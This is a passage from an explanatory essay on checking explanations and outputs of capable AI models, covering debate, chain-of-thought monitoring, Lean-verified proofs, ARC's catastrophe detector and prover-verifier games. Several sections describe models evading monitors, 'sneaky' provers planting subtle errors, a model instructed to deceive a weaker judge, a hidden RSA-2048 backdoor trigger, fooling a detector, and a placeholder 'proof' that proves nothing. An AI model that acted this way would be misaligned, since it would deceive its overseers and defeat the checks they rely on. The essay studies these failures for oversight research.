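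The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

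These results don't show that people will believe false explanations of a model. There is no correct level of support for a policy, so changing someone's mind about one doesn't necessarily mislead them. The AI had instructions to persuade, nobody argued the other side, and the researchers didn't test whether people could predict anything better afterwards. A reader who doubts an explanation of a model can try it on a new input, but there is no comparable test for an opinion about taxes. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

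People's difficulty in telling true claims from false ones when many arrive at once probably does carry over. A detailed explanation of a superhuman model could contain dozens of claims about things the reader has never seen. She can take longer over a document than over a live chat, but the extra time helps little if she can't check the claims.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a justification written afterwards, this *chain of thought* can help the model work out its answer, so it may record steps on which the answer depends. Developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, usually with another AI model. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose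 endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile.

OpenAI's statements have since become less reassuring. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over this text as good news for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

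In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, and judged it less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

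The design of future models may matter more. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried that other companies would take this technique further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor.

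Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to avoid training this text to "look nice", other things being equal. Rewarding reasoning for its appearance would select for approval, as in the example with the drafts.

Even honest reasoning may not explain much. It can reveal that a model plans to cheat without revealing how the model recognised the opportunity. Evidence is mixed on whether such reasoning helps others predict the model's behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the reasoning helped an AI reader much more than a justification written afterwards. But in the earlier experiment with yes-or-no questions, Hong and Roth found no clear advantage for the reasoning, and AI readers did slightly better on average with the justifications.

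### Letting a second model argue back

One response is to give the judge help from a second AI system as capable as the explainer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so judges should do well if false claims are harder to defend than to refute. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people's usual situation is consultancy, because they are deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

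In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short arguments each, one copy defending a true statement and the other a false one. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers first planted a false belief about the general subject in about half of the human judges, but not in the AI judges in the table.

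| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, after a debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

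Debate helped people, but 57.6% accuracy is still poor when guessing would be right half the time. The advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The percentages imply about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with groups that size, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

Combining judgments raised accuracy from 46% to 65% when small groups of people voted after a debate and confident members' votes counted more. Group discussion did not improve accuracy further.

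### Where the gain disappears

In several earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Each side could quote what the other had left out. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Explanations of networks fall between these two cases, because an auditor may have access to every weight but can't read them all. A debater could still help by pointing her to the few that matter.

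In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score averaged how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

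In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic was present and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first response.

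A stronger judge may also need a different kind of help from a weaker one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of the two stronger judges by about 3%. Cooperation also has a risk, because two similar models can agree on the same mistake.

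Rhetoric can also sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that later arguments returned to. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

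Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the study used only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the two in which the truthful side went first may have been easier to judge.

Training models to debate can have the same problem. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and trained it to convince the judge that solutions were wrong. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers used the answer key as the reward. More importantly, accuracy did not collapse after peaking with the critic. But this worked only because they limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limiting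 length had also removed the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones on its own. So a model can identify the right answer and still have trouble convincing a weaker judge of it.

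### Giving the judge something to check

No judge in these experiments was asked whether an explanation of a network was faithful, but the results suggest that checking claims against evidence may help. In the detective study, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may be more likely both to cite evidence and to reach the right verdict. But it fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that critics helped when judges tested their claims.

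A critic's objections to an explanation of a model are unusually easy to check. In the loan example, a critic could object to "because of x1" by describing an applicant with a steady income whom the model would refuse. The reader can then run the model on that applicant instead of deciding which side sounds more convincing.

Even a partial check can make approval informative again. In the example with ten drafts, suppose readers first test one prediction from each draft, which rules out 90% of the unfaithful drafts and none of the faithful ones. If they then rate the remaining drafts as before, the winner is faithful about 93% of the time instead of 50%. With an unlimited number of drafts, it would still be faithful about 89% of the time.

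This assumes that the model hasn't adapted to the check. If training rewards explanations that pass, and the model can anticipate which claims people will test, it may learn to get those claims right while only making the rest appealing. The check therefore has to be independent of the model, and people should choose at least some of the claims to test after the model has committed to an explanation.

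The reader can also make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for this by separating how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If each happens at most 10% of the time, a false claim gets through one check at most 20% of the time, and through three independent checks less than 1% of the time. But a person's mistakes may not be independent, because someone who misunderstands what a check is testing may make the same mistake all three times.

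## What a formal check leaves to human judgement

A person who tests an explanation by hand can misunderstand the test. A program that checks a proof applies the same rules every time, and it can be far simpler than whatever wrote the proof. But somebody still has to choose what to prove, and the program doesn't check whether that choice was a good one.

### Why a simple checker can be enough

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the two primes are hundreds of digits long, a laptop can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

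A formal proof can be much easier to check than to find. It is a list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten possible moves at each. A blind search might go through 10⁵⁰ sequences, while a checker looks at only 50 steps. A more capable author finds the right sequence sooner, but the checker's task stays the same. So a program that contains only the rules can verify a superhuman mathematician's formal proofs.

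In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. The 17 hours include translating the proof into a formal language, so the check alone must have taken less.

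Some claims are hard to check. Running the bank's model once shows whether it refuses a particular applicant with a steady income. But the claim that it never refuses such an applicant covers every case, and for a large network it may have no proof short enough to write down. Similarly, a chess player can check that a line of play wins a queen in two moves, but nobody knows a short proof that a quiet bishop move is the best move.

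How much easier it is to check a solution than to find one is also partly conjecture. The 3-SAT problem is to set a list of yes-or-no variables so that many small conditions all hold. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the conditions. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, the time needed to find a setting grows exponentially with the number of variables. Inc. Russia reports that in late October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm that counts all the valid settings in less than exponential time. Three specialists, including two of those who developed the hypothesis, agreed to examine the result. If it holds, finding a setting is easier than most computer scientists believed, though it could still be much harder than checking one.

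### The theorem someone meant to prove

OpenAI released that result with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Without such a version, specialists have to check the proof. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

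Lean reduces how much anyone has to read. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten further results, each with a formal proof, in a 249-page document (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Someone who trusts Lean can skip the proofs but still has to read the formal statements and the definitions they use, because Lean establishes only that the proof supports the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

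A formal statement can differ from what its author meant in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A mathematician who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture about differences into a trivial one. A statement can also be true because it applies to nothing. "The model approves every applicant who has a steady income and has no steady income" is easy to prove, since there are no such applicants. If a mistake makes a statement easier to prove, an automated search will tend to find the easy proof, and Lean will accept it.

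On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and a program verifies the solutions.

The definitions need the same care. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument themselves and published a companion paper the same day. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), an essay arguing for more public funding of mathematics, describes two later attempts to formalise the result. In the first, Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and an automated system filled the gap with placeholder structures. Lean accepted the code, although it proved nothing. In the second, a team completed the formalisation by assuming two deep theorems. That proof is sound, but it shows only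 that the conjecture is false if the two theorems are true.

People also have to trust the checker. Lean passes each finished proof to its *kernel*, a program small enough for specialists to inspect, and other programs can recheck the proof. Lean can also list the axioms a proof relies on, but readers can't rely on this list alone because it wouldn't reveal a placeholder hidden in a definition.

A certificate also covers only the formal proof, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the formal and written proofs of the Navier–Stokes result don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician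 who studies the paper to learn why it holds is reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

### What became of the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model produced in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

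The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean catches this sort of mistake, because a line with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the line before. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting the claims in others.

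Accounts differ on who noticed the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the errors in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article, dated late November, still gives the formalised share as about 42%. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that aren't in Lean, which are more than half of the total.

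Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formalised results first.

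Even a complete set of Lean proofs would have left mathematicians with plenty to do. According to a colleague, one mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript about a favourite problem of his. A Lean proof may show him that the result is true without helping him use its ideas elsewhere. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

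An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted before the October release recommends formal proofs wherever possible. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this wasn't an endorsement. The group wants companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use, and says human understanding is still necessary when machines write the arguments.

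### From theorems to behaviour

Mathematicians have an advantage here, since they usually agree on what a theorem should say. Some claims about AI models are just as clear. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, perfect accuracy means that

M(t) = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) for every t in {0, …, 63}⁴

Anyone can see that this is the intended property, and it concerns only numbers that go into the network and come out of it.

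Suppose someone defines "the model does no harm" as "no output leaves anyone worse off than silence would have". To turn this into a specification, she needs a measure of how well off people are, a period over which to apply it, a way to weigh a small harm to one person against a large benefit to another, and a description of how outputs lead to events. The same instructions for opening a lock help both a tenant who has lost her keys and a burglar, so no property of the text alone can separate the two cases.

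A verifier might certify a property that is easy to state, such as that a bank's model makes the same decision when the applicant's recorded sex changes and everything else stays the same. But the model could still treat women worse by penalising occupations or working hours that are more common among them. The certificate would be correct, but a court would still have to decide whether it is enough to reject a complaint of discrimination.

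People must also choose which inputs the specification covers. A guarantee that covers only this year's loan applications may not hold for applications made during a recession. If the specification covers every possible input, a usable model may fail the check because of cases that will never arise.

### A second model in place of a definition

ARC's plan avoids defining harm by hand. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a *catastrophe detector* C, a program that labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). A company could build one from several copies of a language model such as GPT-5, which would investigate whether M was doing anything suspicious. The company would then train two things against each other. One is a distribution D of inputs, which training adjusts to raise

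E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

the probability that C reports a catastrophe. The other is M, which training adjusts to lower it. M would therefore practise on the situations most likely to make it fail.

The property is now exact, since "C outputs 0" has a definite meaning for every output. But C now has to define harm, which is still difficult. ARC acknowledges that if M were "smarter" than C, it could work out how to make C approve a catastrophic output. ARC's work on matching random sampling aims to estimate accurately how often C reports a catastrophe, but this wouldn't help, because the estimate would measure C's verdicts rather than real catastrophes.

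The difference between checking and finding can also work against the developers. ARC gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't trigger the behaviour because they can't find the factors. ARC therefore wants D to include distributions that nobody could sample from, and wants to estimate M's behaviour on them from M's structure. Running C on every output after release instead might not be practical, because C could take much longer to run than M.

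ARC's proposed answer to a model that fools its detector has several steps. First, the developers make C robust enough that M can fool it only by deliberately trying. Next, they build an explanation of why C usually outputs 0 during training. A second detector A uses this explanation to flag any input on which C outputs 0 for an unusual reason. M then trains to lower

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

so an output counts as bad if either detector objects. If M tampers with the evidence that C examines, C may output 0, but A should output 1 because the usual reason is missing.

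This remedy works only if M is mostly honest while the developers build the explanation. If M fools C throughout training, fooling C is the usual reason, and A has nothing unusual to flag. The remedy is also a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC has mostly put on hold.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach describes the world explicitly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed combining three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect what happens outside it. A *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is out of reach, the certificate can instead bound a probability:

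P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

Suppose an AI controls the traffic lights at a crossroads, and the specification requires that cars never collide. The world model includes the longest distance a car needs to stop and assumes that drivers obey red lights. The verifier proves that the AI's timing prevents collisions under these assumptions. On an icy morning, cars need more room than the model allows, and two of them collide although the proof contains no mistake. The designers can extend the model to cover ice, but then the lights have to change more slowly all year. They also have to add a requirement that traffic keeps moving, because an AI that left every light red would satisfy the original specification.

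Andrew Dickson makes the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only to the extent that the world model is right. A crossroads is fairly simple to model, but the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in anything like the necessary detail. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the measurements such a model would need.

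One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of detailed. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse every sequence it can't show to be harmless, without having to simulate an epidemic. If its model exaggerates the danger, the company loses customers but doesn't put lives at risk. This is a good answer for a machine with one narrow job, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant, where the equivalent rule would block most requests, including legitimate ones.

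A system can also compare its world model with events as they happen. If sensors at the crossroads record a car that stops later than the model allows, a simple backup program can take over the lights. This limits the damage from errors that show up gradually, but it comes too late if the first error does all the harm.

Another objection is that verifiers can handle only small networks. Supporters answer that nobody has to verify the network itself, because a large, untrusted AI could attach a proof to each plan it produces, and a simple gatekeeper could block any plan whose proof fails. The AI would do the hard search, and the gatekeeper would need only the rules for checking proofs. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple has directed at ARIA, a British government research agency, has pursued this idea.

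AI systems can now write formal proofs of research-level theorems, which should make certificates easier to produce and makes this part of the proposal more plausible. Park recommends requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state their critical claims in a form that a machine can check. But he concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. The first attempt to formalise the Erdős result failed because Lean's libraries lacked some number theory that people had already worked out on paper, whereas no comparable account of "harm" exists on paper to formalise.

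Letting an AI also write the specification and the world model would save labour, but it would bring back the problems of the previous section. People would have to judge whether a long formal document written by a more capable author means what they want it to mean. They could at least test it on examples. A specification that permits an obviously terrible outcome is wrong whoever wrote it, and a second, adversarial AI could search for such outcomes, though finding none would not prove that the specification is free of errors.

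### Whether a model has to be understood before use

Formal guarantees cover so little that people need other grounds for deciding whether to use an AI for important decisions. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that understanding how the AI works should not be the deciding condition. The paper treats evidence from inside a model as valuable, but argues that people don't need to understand a system if they can check its outputs independently, and that understanding it is not enough if nobody has limited what it may do, monitors it, answers for it, hears complaints or can withdraw it.

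They argue in part that a model should be approved for a particular use, because its ability varies between similar tasks. In one field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. They also note that societies license surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, relying on examinations, supervised practice, liability and the power to revoke a licence. Knowing what is inside a model doesn't always help. In a clinical study, Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting a hazard in a model's internal representations and seeing it reflected in the model's output.

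In place of transparency, they propose scoring each deployment on six requirements, with v = 1 if a requirement is met and 0 if it isn't:

VC(d) = min(v₁, …, v₆)

Because the score is the minimum, one missing requirement blocks the deployment d, however well the others are met. Konrad and colleagues also rated how well existing rules in five areas meet the requirements. Their ratings for three of those areas are below.

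| Area | Limited scope | Checkable outputs | Monitoring | Accountability | Right to contest | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

All five areas have at least one "low". If a "low" counts as a missing requirement, the rule would block deployments that rely on today's protections in any of these areas. That includes medicine, where only 62 of 692 approved AI devices had documents containing a prospective study of their performance after release. A hospital or bank could do better than the rules require, but the proposal is still stricter than its opposition to an "open box" test might suggest.

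A Lean proof is the clearest case for accepting an output without understanding the model that produced it. If a mathematician has read the formal statement and trusts Lean's kernel, knowing how the model found the proof gives her no further assurance about the theorem, even if the model is completely opaque or trying to deceive her. But she has approved only that one output, and the proof gives her no reason to let the same model run a laboratory. This fits the argument that approval should be for a specific use.

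Predictions are harder to check in criminal justice. Some American courts consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers can compare scores with outcomes among people who were not detained. But if a judge detains a defendant partly because of a high score, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have reoffended if released.

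Transparency alone wouldn't solve this. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS did no better than a simple model with two features. Anyone could read that model in full, yet the detained man still couldn't show that its prediction about him was wrong. But he could notice that it had used the wrong age or number of past convictions. With a secret formula, he might not know which facts to dispute. So transparency matters more when nobody can check the output.

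Konrad and colleagues accept that some domains have no adequate check. In those domains, they would not let AI make consequential decisions by itself, but they would let it advise a named person who takes responsibility. That is reasonable when the AI is no more capable than the person. If the AI is superhuman, the person may be able to judge little more than whether its advice sounds right, and being accountable for the decision doesn't give them a way to check the advice.

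Their argument is weakest for a model that might behave well only while people are testing it, because a good track record wouldn't distinguish it from an honest model. Konrad and colleagues concede that looking inside the model may be the most direct way to detect such deception, and that this internal evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Some understanding may therefore be needed after all to use the most concerning models safely.

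The comparison with surgeons also becomes less helpful as models improve, because surgeons have other surgeons to examine them. Konrad and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest measuring how evaluators' accuracy changes as a model's ability approaches their own, but measuring accuracy requires someone who knows the right answers.

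## Proposals that combine human reading with formal checks

A certificate covers only what someone has been able to specify, and human approval is unreliable when the system that writes an explanation is more capable than the person who reads it. Several research groups are therefore trying to produce both something people can read and something a machine can check. Compact proofs partly do this, since a person's insight shapes the proof, but the certificate covers the network's accuracy and not the insight.

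To compare the proposals, it helps to ask what a person reads, what a machine checks, and what guarantees that the two concern the same thing. For example, a bank could send an applicant a clear letter and hold a valid certificate about its model, but the certificate gives her no reason to believe the letter unless something connects them.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong language model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a much weaker one, the *verifier*, could check. The verifier's score is a language model's judgment, so a high score does not prove that a solution is correct. The researchers hoped that people would also find these solutions easier to check.

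They aimed for two properties. Write h(x) for the prover's solution to a problem x, and v(x, z) for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution z:

completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: v(x, z) = 0 for every incorrect z that a prover of the same kind could write

Real models only approximate this. Training used school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly and the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that it scored highly. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, so tricks that had worked on earlier verifiers stopped working. As in debate, one role tries to mislead the judge, but here the judge sees only one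 solution at a time.

The sneaky solutions became subtler in later rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round gets its arithmetic right but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so Shawna's father is 75 instead of 45.

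To find out whether people benefited, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The starting model had trained on mathematics written by people, and its solutions were easy to judge. Training it only to get correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. When the model had prover-verifier training instead, people judged its solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

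People also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions over the rounds. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten judges. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

The helpful prover's performance improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The method also depends on the gap in computing power between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and at equal size the verifier didn't become harder to fool. In both cases the solutions were hard to read, though the researchers can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If the method does fail when the verifier is too weak, a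 strongly superhuman prover might need a verifier that is also more capable than people. The verifier's approval would then be poor evidence that a person could check the solution.

The person and the verifier read the same text, so no information can be lost between them. But the text is about the problem, not the model. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify an answer regardless of how the model reached it, from an account of the model's reasoning. A verified answer may be enough for a mathematics problem, but not for an auditor who wants to know how a model will behave next year.

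### Reducing the tax

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a *solver* only to get correct answers, then trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, but training discourages it from making a wrong answer look convincing.

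The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and its translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. They acknowledge that the gap may be partly because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people, so they have shown that the translations keep the solver's accuracy but not that people find them easier to check.

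Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, which was true of 99.8% of translations on a test set. This condition is much weaker than matching the solver's reasoning. If the solver had memorised the answer from its training data, the translator could still write a neat calculation that the solver never performed. Separating the solver from the translator preserves accuracy, but people no longer read the working that the model produced on its way to the answer, as they did in the original method.

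A highly accurate model can still write reasoning that helps a weaker one. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models and cut each off at successive points. They gave each partial text to a small model and measured how often it then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first for accuracy but eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Kimi's reasoning was also among the longest and most repetitive, so text that helps a small model may still be tedious for a person to read.

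Reasoning can be helpful without being honest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a test in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the right answer to each of 198 difficult science questions and told to defend a wrong one. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, could exchange up to 12 rounds of messages with it before deciding. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 6.1% of the time, rising to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its opponent was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These rates cover only two ways of deceiving, and a model trained against this particular verifier, as the sneaky prover was, might fool it more often.

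### Building models that are easier to explain

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

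The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the network was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

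The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind and another indicates which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. If this explanation is right, a long enough list should dilute the average until a nested list looks like a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, which made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than a good score on sampled inputs, because the explanation predicted a failure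 that the original tests hadn't shown.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in a dense model.

The overhead is much larger than the legibility tax. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Interpreting them also takes a lot of human work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

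Barbiero and colleagues dispute that interpretability has to reduce ability, and report interpretable language models that match ordinary ones. But unlike Gao and colleagues, they don't require every connection in a model to be readable. They require its output to depend on concepts that its user shares, combined in ways the user can follow. Their result therefore doesn't show that Gao and colleagues could have avoided the loss of ability.

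For existing dense models, Gao and colleagues propose *bridges*. They train a sparse model along with maps that convert between its activations and the dense model's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect.

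One proposal is to build a sparse model of one important subject, such as deception, and bridge it to the dense model, instead of explaining everything. A person would read the sparse model but rely on the dense one. Training makes the bridge accurate on average, so the sparse model could lack something that the dense model does only rarely.

### Readable theories with probabilities

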